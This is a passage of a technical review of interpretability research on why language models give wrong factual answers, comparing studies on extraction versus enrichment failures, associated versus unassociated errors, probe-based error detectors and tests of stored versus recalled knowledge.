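None of this overturns the broad pattern, but it leaves unclear what the noisy runs represent. If many of them still favoured the wrong answer, the experiment identifies components that strengthen an error, but not components whose repair would produce the right answer.

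The published experiment also measured MLPs only at the subject and attention only at the last position, so it couldn't have detected a contribution from late MLPs at the last position. The first version did examine those MLPs and named them, alongside attention, as an important source of errors. Chughtai and colleagues had found that they supply nearly a third of the right answer's score in a smaller Pythia model, so leaving them out may make attention look more responsible than it is.

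Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to strengthen the true answer in the MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. They tested Llama-2 on rephrased versions of questions it had got wrong in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its accuracy rose to 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Outward signs of each kind

To see whether the division shows up outside the model's layers, the researchers compared the two kinds of error on four measures. Association is the inner product of the input vectors of the subject and an answer. Robustness is the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the true answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, so higher entropy means less certainty.

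| Measure | Enrichment / extraction, published version | Corresponding groups, first version | Requires the true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the true answer | 0.47 / 1.17 | 0.40 / 0.88 | Yes |
| Association with the model's answer | 0.81 / 1.69 | 0.85 / 2.03 | No |
| Robustness to noise | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.51 | Yes |
| Entropy | 4.54 / 4.76 | 4.39 / 4.17 | No |

The published figures are averages over three models, while the first version's figures cover only Llama-2 and use the older sorting method. The differences in association and robustness appear in both versions, which makes them more credible.

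The entropy result reversed between the paper's first version and the published one. According to the published text, models are less certain when they make enrichment failures, but the table shows lower entropy for these errors, which means the models were more certain. The claim matched the numbers in the first version, and the researchers probably kept the sentence when they changed the sorting rule and added models. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, entropy isn't a dependable sign of which kind of error has occurred.

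In both kinds of error, the subject is more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the true one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* attributes errors in general to frequent but false associations that outweigh true ones. Yu and colleagues apply this idea mainly to extraction failures, but the imbalance is larger in enrichment failures, where the wrong answer's association is 1.7 times the true answer's, compared with 1.4 times in extraction failures. The two kinds of error differ more clearly in the overall strength of the subject's associations, which are stronger for both answers in extraction failures.

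An inner product of input vectors is also a crude measure of association because it leaves out everything that enrichment adds. The tokenizer also often splits a rare name into several pieces that occur in many unrelated words.

The robustness figures mean that noise made the model prefer the true answer in 55% of samples for extraction failures, but in only 14% for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction failure the model is "one step away" from the right answer. A simpler possibility is that noise damages the subject's name, and with it the link that made "Chicago" the top answer for Nulisch. The choice between two American cities could then be close to random. "April" never depended much on the name, so noise has little effect on it.

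The average log ratio of 11.7 also counts against "one step away". At that ratio, the wrong answer is about 120,000 times as probable as the true one, although the average includes both kinds of error. One could separate the two explanations by checking how often noise makes the model prefer an unrelated city, such as Denver. If noise did this nearly as often, the 55% would not be evidence about Dallas.

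### Errors that may not be errors

The paper's first example of an extraction failure is "Vladmir Nabokov was born in", which Llama-2 completes with "Russia". The dataset labels "Germany" as the correct answer, but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. The rule can't correct for this because it looks for the labelled answer among the subject's attributes. Nabokov lived in Germany for years, so "Germany" could easily rank in the top 1%.

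The example of an enrichment failure has a different problem, which is that its prompt is ambiguous. The model completes "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December", but "formed in" can introduce a date as well as a place. "December" may therefore not be one of the nonsensical answers that Yu and colleagues say are common for such questions. The model may have ranked a year higher, but the restriction to capitalised words would have excluded it and left a month as the best remaining date. "April" for the Ukrainian magazine could have the same cause. The first version of the paper also attributes the "April" error to GPT-2 XL, so it is unclear which model made it.

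Capitalisation could have created other false errors. The researchers say they kept only answers that begin with a capital letter, but the appendix lists "protein" and "glove" as true answers to sample questions. If such questions remained in the data, the models could not have answered them correctly.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and apparently wrongly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the answer's format or length. Adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the answers. These figures aren't error rates for ParaRel, where the prompts and grading are different, but they are a good reason to read a sample of wrong answers before diagnosing them.

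### What the 1% line can show

The 1% cutoff is a convention. Yu and colleagues show that right answers usually pass it, but they don't show how the two groups would change with a cutoff of 0.5% or 2%. In Llama-2, an error with a best rank of 319 counts as an extraction failure and one with a best rank of 321 counts as an enrichment failure, though there may be no important difference between them.

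Taking the best rank over all layers also makes the test easier to pass by luck. If a random word had an independent 1% chance of passing at each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would pass at least once 28% of the time. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, which lowers this figure. But a plausible answer may pass more often than a random word, because the MLPs may promote many countries for a company or many cities for a singer. The true answer can then pass even if the model hasn't stored the fact.

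The opposite mistake, counting a failed extraction as a failed enrichment, is also possible. The logit lens can miss information that later layers can use, and the rule covers only MLP outputs at one token. Those outputs could lack knowledge stored in attention. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads hold some of the links between subjects and attributes, and Choe and colleagues found that early attention matters as much as early MLPs in some Qwen models.

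*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) uses a stricter test of whether an answer is present. It tests eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of questions about simple facts. It compares each true answer with up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions about the same relation. The true answer counts as readable only if its best score in the middle layers beats every decoy's best score, so a country can't pass just because the model raises the scores of countries in general.

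They repeated the test with three methods of reading answers from the model's internal states: the logit lens, a trained translation that corrects the lens's known bias in middle layers, and a probe trained to distinguish true answers from decoys. As a control, they trained another probe on random labels. In a substantial fraction of the failures, the correct answer was still readable with all three methods, even though the model ranked another word first. The gap between the information present in the model and the answer it selects is therefore not just a flaw of the logit lens.

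Even so, small technical details can distort such readings. In an earlier version of their work, Ruscio and Thompson mistakenly rescaled the final vector twice. The top word they decoded from it then matched the model's actual top word in only 16–88% of checks, depending on the model. After they fixed the mistake, the match rate was 96–100%.

### Failures between retrieval and selection

Ruscio and Thompson read the vectors at the last position, where the model needs the answer, while Yu and colleagues read the MLP outputs at the subject. Some extraction failures may therefore occur because attention never carries "Dallas" from Nulisch's name to the last position. In others, "Dallas" may reach that position, but the model still ranks "Chicago" higher. Yu and colleagues' rule puts both kinds of failure in the same group.

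For the second case, Ruscio and Thompson measure the margin at the output:

margin = score(true answer) − score(strongest rival)

In the invented example of Obama's birthplace, Honolulu scores 4.5 and Chicago 5.5, so Honolulu's margin is −1. The researchers split the margin into a baseline that is about the same for every question and a part specific to the question. The baseline is linked to how common a word is, so it can favor a common wrong answer. But removing the direction associated with word frequency rarely recovered the true answer.

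Raising the true answer's support to the level typical of successful answers put it first for most failures in most of the models. This is limited evidence of hidden knowledge, because enough extra support can put a word first whether or not the model has stored the fact. Most full answers also stayed wrong after the edit corrected their first token. If a model had stored the fact and only failed to select it, it should often be able to complete the answer correctly from the right first token.

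Another paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), uses this idea in a test that doesn't require access to the model's internals. The test gives the model the first token of the true answer and checks whether the model can complete it. For comparison, it also gives the model the beginnings of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand.

Ruscio and Thompson's most informative experiment compares two prompts that ask the same question in different formats, where the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. The subject, the relation and the answer's frequency are therefore the same in both. Patching late-layer vectors at the last position from the successful run into the failing one strengthened the true answer. Patching late MLP outputs had a fairly consistent effect, while patching late attention outputs had a less consistent one.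 This is evidence that extraction failures are not due to attention heads alone, which fits the first version of Yu and colleagues' paper better than the published one.

Selection can also go wrong before the answer has fully formed. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5 3B which continent a country is in. They took the vector at the last position, removed the part that reflects the continent, and isolated a part that reflects which country the question names. Reversing this part at the right depth changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. When an attribute seems to be missing, the cause could therefore be a fault in the earlier information about the subject. Llama, however, showed no sustained effect of this kind.

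Wei and colleagues also point out that a vector may affect the answer either by containing it or by directing later layers to it, and the effect alone doesn't show which. The same ambiguity applies to the early MLP outputs that brought back wrong answers in Yu and colleagues' patching experiment.

Timing may also cause wrong answers. *Before the Word* (2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that require an unstated intermediate subject. The model identified this subject in early layers but took the second step, from that subject to the answer, in late ones. Patching a later vector back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the information was available but may have appeared too late for the layers that could use it.

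Extraction failures can arise even in a very simple model. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained toy models on more facts than they could store. In 78–84% of their errors, the models gave one of the subject's other attributes instead of the one requested, much like answering a question about Obama's birthplace with the city where he worked. Chance would produce this in 0.37% of errors. The correct attribute typically ranked third out of 4,096 in these cases. The models had stored a mixture of each subject's attributes, and the relation wasn't enough to separate them. The experiment didn't include pretrained language models.

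The wider literature nevertheless treats the two categories as settled. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both among the causes of hallucination, and *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites them as two identified failure modes. Neither paper tests the rule that separates the two categories. Other papers make a similar distinction from behaviour alone. For example, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never encoded from facts it can't recall.

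### Signs available at run time

Without the true answer, a detector can use only two of the four outward signs: entropy and the subject's association with the model's own answer. Entropy isn't reliable, but the association is about twice as high in extraction failures as in enrichment failures. A weak link between "Korrespodent" and "April" could therefore raise suspicion. But Yu and colleagues report these measures only for wrong answers. Right answers presumably have strong links to their subjects too, so a strong link between Nulisch and Chicago wouldn't show that "Chicago" was wrong.

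A natural substitute for robustness is to add noise to the subject's name and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably depends little on the subject. Another option is to apply the 1% rule to the answer the model gave. If "April" never ranks highly in the MLP outputs at the subject, the early layers probably didn't supply it. Yu and colleagues tested neither idea. Both should flag guesses much more readily than answers based on a real but irrelevant attribute.

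Detectors that measure a model's attention to the subject or familiarity with it can also substitute for part of the rule, but they may miss enrichment failures about well-known subjects. If a model had learned about Obama's career but not his birthplace, its false answer that he was born in "Chicago" would be such a failure. It would also be an associated error in Cheang and colleagues' terms, so the two classifications don't match.

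The margin suggests looking for extraction failures by checking whether another answer scored almost as high as the chosen one. The gap between the model's top two scores can be measured without labels, but it is similar to the ordinary confidence score and can flag only the failures where those two scores were close.

The first version of Yu and colleagues' paper did include a detector. For each answer by GPT-2 XL, the researchers estimated how much the model's internal values affected the probability of that answer, then trained a linear classifier on these effects. It requires a noisy run and extra computation, but no true answer. On three datasets, it compared with the best of their other internal measures as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

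| Dataset | Effects on the answer | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 70.7% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 60.8% | 60.1% |

The lead is at most 1.5 percentage points, and the comparison leaves out the model's confidence, the baseline that takes the least compute. The published version replaces the detector with the fine-tuning method.

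## Can these signals catch a wrong answer drawn from a real association?

Mostly they can't. Attention to the subject, the subject's representation and the model's confidence all help to catch guesses about unfamiliar people. They do much worse when the model has learned a good deal about the subject and gives a wrong answer associated with it, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on attention to the subject distinguished right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but from associated errors with only 0.58.

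Part of this gap arises because the researchers used attention to sort the errors. But enough of the gap remains in other checks to seriously limit these detectors.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues turned 12,293 Wikidata facts into prompts such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is" and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B complete them. A program compared each answer with the stored one, and another language model judged the answers that didn't match. The Obama example isn't from the data, since birthplaces aren't among the four relations.

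For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ × sum over words of P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ × sum over words of Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose that blocking "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1 (all the probabilities here are invented). If we group all the other words into a single outcome, the divergence is 0.53. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" cuts the probability of "Portland" only from 0.20 to 0.18, the divergence is below 0.001.

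An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave the following groups:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors are therefore 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on a strict cutoff. An error counts as associated only if it depends on its subject more than the average right answer does, and many right answers would fail that test. Some unassociated errors may also depend quite strongly on the subject.

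The rule measures dependence, not whether the wrong answer is linked to the subject in the training text. A birth date off by one day could count as associated, and so could a father's name that the model chose only because it suits the nationality of the subject's surname. Such name-based guesses may be rare in this group, though, because Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2's shortcut answers about invented people hardly changed when they blocked the subject.

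### The same recall process

Cheang and colleagues then followed the three groups through the steps of recall. They measured the average length of the vectors at the subject's tokens. In Llama's middle layers (10 to 15), these vectors were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for right answers, but about the same length for associated errors as for right answers.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the input to an early MLP's final weight matrix and measured how much of it lies along the matrix's main directions:

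overlap = (length of the part along the main directions)² / (length of the whole input)²

The overlap was lower for unassociated errors than for associated ones in both models. The researchers take this as a sign that training fitted the weights to the subjects of right answers and associated errors, but not to those of unassociated errors.

The results by subject popularity fit this explanation. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were right. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were right. Llama's error rate fell from 95% to 48% between these two groups, so popularity does predict errors, but it doesn't help to pick out the associated ones. The researchers' claim that these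 results contradict earlier work linking popularity to errors is therefore too strong.

The next step is the transfer of information from the subject to the last position. The attention contribution was large in the middle layers for both right answers and associated errors, and consistently smaller for unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore lack the smaller contribution that SAT Probe relies on to detect errors.

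The researchers compared the vectors at the last position within each group by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.9 in every group in early layers, because the prompts follow the same few templates and little information about the subjects has reached the last position yet. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for right answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The vectors for unassociated errors stay more similar because less of the information that distinguishes one subject from another reaches the last position.

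### Five detectors on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained and tested three probes separately on each kind of error. The probes read the subject's vector at three neighbouring layers, the attention weights from the last position to the subject, and the last position's vector at the final layer. The researchers also scored the answers by the model's own probability and by the subject's page views. These are the average AUROCs over five random splits:

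| Detector | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Last position's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Every detector does much worse on associated errors. Mistral's confidence has an AUROC of 0.46 on them, which means that the model gives associated errors higher probabilities than right answers slightly more often than not. The appendix gives different figures for two of the Mistral rows, including 0.89 instead of 0.81 for the subject's vector on unassociated errors, but the gap between the two kinds of error remains.

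The best detector in the table, Llama's last-position probe, is still weak in practice. At a cutoff of 0.5, it caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of right answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and flagged 7.5% of right answers. If the rates for associated errors held for the most popular subjects, where 52 of every 100 answers are right and 14 are associated errors, the probe would catch about 8 of the 14 errors and wrongly flag about 17 of the 52 right answers.

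Measuring agreement between repeated answers also works less well on associated errors. The researchers sampled five answers per prompt, using 200 prompts from each group, and scored how well the answers agreed. The AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones in both models. Agreement detected associated errors better than a single answer's probability did, but it requires extra runs.

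### How much does the sorting build in?

The rule selects associated errors by whether blocking attention to the subject changes them, so a strong attention contribution is to be expected. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this. As an independent check, they corrupted the vectors at the subject's tokens and at the last position, which affected right answers and associated errors similarly.

The check at the subject's tokens is not fully independent of the sorting rule, because a corrupted vector at "Obama" can affect the answer only through attention, and the rule already measures how much the answer depends on that route. The check at the last position comes after attention has transferred the subject's information, but it tends to give larger shifts when the original output is concentrated on a few words.

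The same property of the measure affects the sorting rule. If blocking the subject cuts an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.02, the drop is 90%, about the same proportion as for "Chicago" in the earlier example. But the divergence is only 0.07, compared with 0.53 for "Chicago". An uncertain answer can therefore depend heavily on the subject and still count as unassociated. As a result, the rule tends to put confident errors in the associated group and uncertain ones in the unassociated group.

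This probably explains part of the gap in the table's confidence row and in agreement between repeated answers. Cheang and colleagues report that the model spreads its probability over many names in unassociated errors, but concentrates it on a few in right answers and associated errors. They attribute this difference to the strength of the transfer from the subject, but the sorting rule would produce some of it anyway. A measure of relative loss, such as the percentage by which the answer's probability falls, would test confidence more fairly.

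Page views are the best independent evidence because they don't come from the model. In Llama, they separate unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.87 but do no better than chance on associated errors, so the two groups of errors concern different kinds of people. The lengths of the subject's vectors are also fairly independent of how the errors were sorted. Llama rescales these vectors before attention uses them, so a longer vector doesn't by itself transfer more information.

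On Llama's unassociated errors, the best probe beats page views by only 0.06, so the probes' high scores there could come mostly from recognising obscure people. Page views don't help detect associated errors, but the last-position probe still reaches 0.69 on them. Associated errors are therefore the better test of whether a detector picks up anything about the particular answer.

The four relations could also affect the scores. Cheang and colleagues don't break the groups down by relation. If right answers are mostly birth dates and unassociated errors are mostly mothers' names, a probe on the last position can score well by detecting only which relation the prompt is about. This could also explain the 0.69 on associated errors. Computing the AUROC separately for each relation, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did, would remove this problem.

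Grading mistakes would have the opposite effect and make associated errors look harder to detect than they are. Elizabeth Taylor had seven husbands. If Wikidata's stored answer were Mike Todd, a model that named Richard Burton would be marked wrong although it had recalled a true fact. Such an answer would probably land in the associated group, because it depends on the subject, and no detector should be able to tell it from a right answer. If a share m of the associated errors were really right answers, a detector's measured score would be roughly

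measured AUROC = (1 − m) × true AUROC + m × 0.5

If m were 20%, an arbitrary figure, the last-position probe's true AUROC on Llama would be 0.74 instead of 0.69, and the attention probe's would be 0.60 instead of 0.58. Grading mistakes would have to be very common for the true AUROCs to match those for unassociated errors.

### Is there any sign of the error inside the model?

In the first version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (October 2025), Cheang and colleagues concluded that models don't encode truthfulness in their internal states, and that errors drawn from real associations leave "no internal cues". The version they published at ACL in July 2026 has a milder title and refers to "limited internal cues". It concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something.

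The data fit the milder conclusion better. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's last-position probe on associated errors is 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. This interval understates the uncertainty because each split uses 1,200 of the same 1,406 errors, but the score is still too high to support the claim that there are no cues.

The revised version also reports how well the groups form separate clusters at the last position. In Llama, the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.40 for right answers and unassociated errors but 0.002 for right answers and associated errors. The second pair overlaps overall, but the two groups could still differ along a single direction, since the vectors have thousands of entries. A linear probe is trained to find such a direction, so its AUROC is the better test.

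Even the 0.69 may underestimate what the model's internals contain. The probe reads only the final layer, and middle layers have often worked better in other studies. It also reads the prompt's last token, before the model has written its answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that probes detect errors best at the answer's tokens.

Luo and colleagues also tested what such probes rely on, using 12 models and four sets of questions. They blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's verdict on the model's answer changed. It changed for some answers, so the probe had relied on information flowing from the question. For others, the verdict stayed the same, and mostly did so even when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer.

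The second result is evidence that internal signals reflect more than recall from the subject. However, the verdicts that stayed the same without the question mostly concerned less popular subjects, where the model was less accurate. On popular subjects, probes tended to depend on the flow of information from the question, which associated errors share with right answers. Luo and colleagues didn't test associated errors separately, so it's unclear how much the answer's own tokens would help detect them.

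Results on other confident errors suggest that a model's internals contain some usable information. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a probe on questions about financial documents, counting only cases where the model gave the same answer eight times out of eight. The probe ran before the model began its answer and reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, close to the 0.69 for associated errors. But the prompt contains the evidence for these questions, so the errors may come from misreading or bad arithmetic instead of a misleading association.

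### Measuring the association directly

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, which appeared a month after the first version of Cheang and colleagues' paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured or controlled the strength of an association without blocking any attention. Their results therefore don't depend on the earlier paper's sorting rule.

In their first experiment, they invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on some of them. They linked each surname to particular attributes with a strength ρ:

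probability that a person has the surname's attribute = ρ + (1 − ρ) / number of possible values

At ρ = 0, surnames contain no information about the attributes. At ρ = 0.9 with 100 possible cities, about 90% of people with a given surname were born in the same city, so a model can confidently guess the birth city of someone it has never seen. As ρ rose, every type of detector got worse, including linear probes, an attention score and several measures of uncertainty. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented people.

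For real facts, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

association = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

In an invented example, Obama appears in 1,000 articles, Chicago in 9,000 and both in 500, so their association is 500 / 9,500, or about 5%. The researchers divided the answers into five groups by this measure. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, all the detectors got steadily worse as association rose, and most were barely better than chance in the top group. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, whose internals the researchers couldn't read, also became more confident and consistent in their answers as association rose.

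This supports the main finding in larger and newer models, and with a different definition of association. Cheang and colleagues measured whether an answer depended on the subject, while Wang and colleagues measured how often the subject and answer appear together. Neither study measured both. An experiment that did so on the same answers would show whether the same errors meet both definitions.

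Wang and colleagues also analyse confidence in a simplified regression model. In one region of its data, the label is +1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the rest, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that generalises well will predict close to 0.98 for new points in that region. A detector that accepts any prediction above a fixed threshold lower than 0.98 will therefore accept all of these predictions.

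The proof treats every confident prediction about a new point as a detection failure, although 99% of these predictions are right. The model's confidence is reasonable, but nothing distinguishes the rare wrong predictions from the rest. The same may be true of many associated errors, because following a strong association is usually a good strategy. The theorem concerns only confidence, so it doesn't rule out detecting errors with a probe that reads something else.

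Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, found a similar overlap in a different task. They asked a model which of two scientists fitted a description, and neutralised one keyword of the description at a time, such as an award or a university. This changed the model's preference between the two candidates by 0.453 on average when its original answer was wrong and by 0.500 when it was right, so a strong influence from one part of the prompt did not indicate an error.

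The two keywords in a pair pulled towards opposite candidates slightly more often when the answer was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%). Tong and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses the direction of these effects as well as their size. An attention weight has no such direction, which may be one reason the attention probe did so badly on associated errors.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) cites Cheang and colleagues' results as consistent with the view that early signals measure familiarity instead of truth. Brzezinka extended the earlier Polish experiments to 12 models and 1,200 real people and places. In the largest Bielik model, the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least popular tenth of subjects to 68% for the most popular, and the familiarity score rose too. About a third of the answers on the most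 familiar subjects were still wrong. In the two models tested, familiarity added some information about errors beyond popularity as measured by page views. But Brzezinka didn't sort the errors by their dependence on the subject, so we can't tell from these results how many were associated.

### Good averages with a weak spot

None of this conflicts with the good overall scores that Yuksekgonul and colleagues and others report. A detector's AUROC on a mixture of errors is the weighted average of its scores on each kind, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer contains one kind of error or the other:

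overall AUROC = share associated × AUROC on associated + share unassociated × AUROC on unassociated

Consider Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, of which 14% are associated errors and 34% are unassociated. As an illustration that isn't in the paper, suppose a single attention detector had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.92 on the two kinds. Its overall score would be

(14 / 48) × 0.58 + (34 / 48) × 0.92 = 0.82

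The detector is close to guessing on the 29% of errors that are associated, yet its AUROC is still a respectable 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.87 on the whole dataset, where only 16% of errors are associated.

The 0.82 is probably optimistic. Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, and a single probe's fit would be a compromise between them. They also measured the 0.92 on subjects of all kinds, so part of it reflects the difference between famous and obscure people, which is much smaller within the most popular group.

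When Cheang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error, the score dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Averaging could account for most of that drop if the 0.8 covers all the errors in the mixed test. With equal numbers of each kind, the formula gives Llama's last-position probe a score of 0.81 even if it is as good on each kind as the separately trained probes. The researchers instead conclude that training on associated errors makes a probe worse at detecting unassociated ones.

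The overall score also depends on how often a model answers when it knows little. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that an answer which admits uncertainty, such as "I am not sure but maybe", shouldn't count as a hallucination. By that definition, a model that admits uncertainty mainly about unfamiliar people would have fewer unassociated errors to detect, but about as many associated ones. Refusal training also reduces unassociated errors more than associated ones. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions behind its unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those behind associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

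Suppose a model stopped making four fifths of its unassociated errors about popular subjects but still made all its associated ones. Of every 100 original answers, about 7 would still be unassociated errors and 14 would be associated errors. The detector in the illustration would score 0.69 instead of 0.82, even though neither of its two component scores had changed. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each kind of error, which would make such a shift visible.

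## How many errors come from missing knowledge and how many from failed access?

A detector of weak recall can catch only errors where recall was weak, so its value depends on how many errors come from missing knowledge. Published counts vary widely because researchers define and test for stored knowledge in different ways.

Yu and colleagues looked for the true answer in what the MLPs add at the subject. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject to see whether the wrong answer depended on it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, posted in February 2026, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion checked whether a model could state the fact in another context. These are the shares of errors in which each test found something stored:

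| Category | Model | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction failure | Llama-2 7B | 77.9% |
| Extraction failure | Pythia 6.9B | 69.8% |
| Extraction failure | GPT-J | 32.7% |
| Associated error | Llama-3-8B | 16.0% (1,406 of 8,787) |
| Associated error | Mistral 7B | 14.4% (1,284 of 8,939) |
| Recall failure | GPT-5.2 | 72% |

### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

Calderon and colleagues use only a model's answers, so they can test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each. They discarded ambiguous questions, checked by hand the facts that were hardest for the strongest models, and kept 2,150 facts. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

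One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers show it the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. The model then either continues the text or answers a question about the bassist. These passages are typically about 100 words long and imitate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data.

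To find out whether the model also knows the fact, they ask four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two reverse the direction and ask for the band. The model answers every question eight times, and the researchers compute

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without it. (The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.)

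The researchers test encoding without thinking, the intermediate text that a model can write before it answers, because a model might use thinking to work out a fact it hadn't stored. They test knowledge both with and without it. The results sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 10.4% |
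| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 56.7% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. GPT-5.2 still failed on 24.4% of the facts with thinking. Recall failures made up 17.6 of those percentage points, or 72% of its failures. Without thinking, 82% of its failures involved encoded facts.

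### One success against four

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. Then 99% of facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known, even though every question was equally difficult. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still inflates the number of recall failures.

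Without thinking, GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%, but it passed both for only about 65%. A user who asked only direct questions would therefore see failures on about 17% of these facts, half the roughly 35% that fail when both directions are required. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% of the unknown facts. Requiring success in both directions is a reasonable definition of robust knowledge, but it makes the 72% a poor estimate of the share of wrong answers that users see.

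The passage can also give away part of the answer. The instructions for choosing facts give the fungus that causes Panama disease as an excellent example. The answer is *Fusarium oxysporum*, and the passage already calls the disease Fusarium wilt. Later checks were meant to remove facts that are easy to guess, but a model could still get some answers from hints in the passage.

The effect of thinking is the best evidence that the encoding test measures what a model has encoded. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts that they didn't encode. This difference would be hard to explain if the test's passages had mostly helped models guess. Thinking also made these models' correct answers more consistent, so the gain didn't come only from trying more varied answers.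 The researchers concede that some of the gain could come from reasoning over related facts.

### Popularity, direction and size

The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models.

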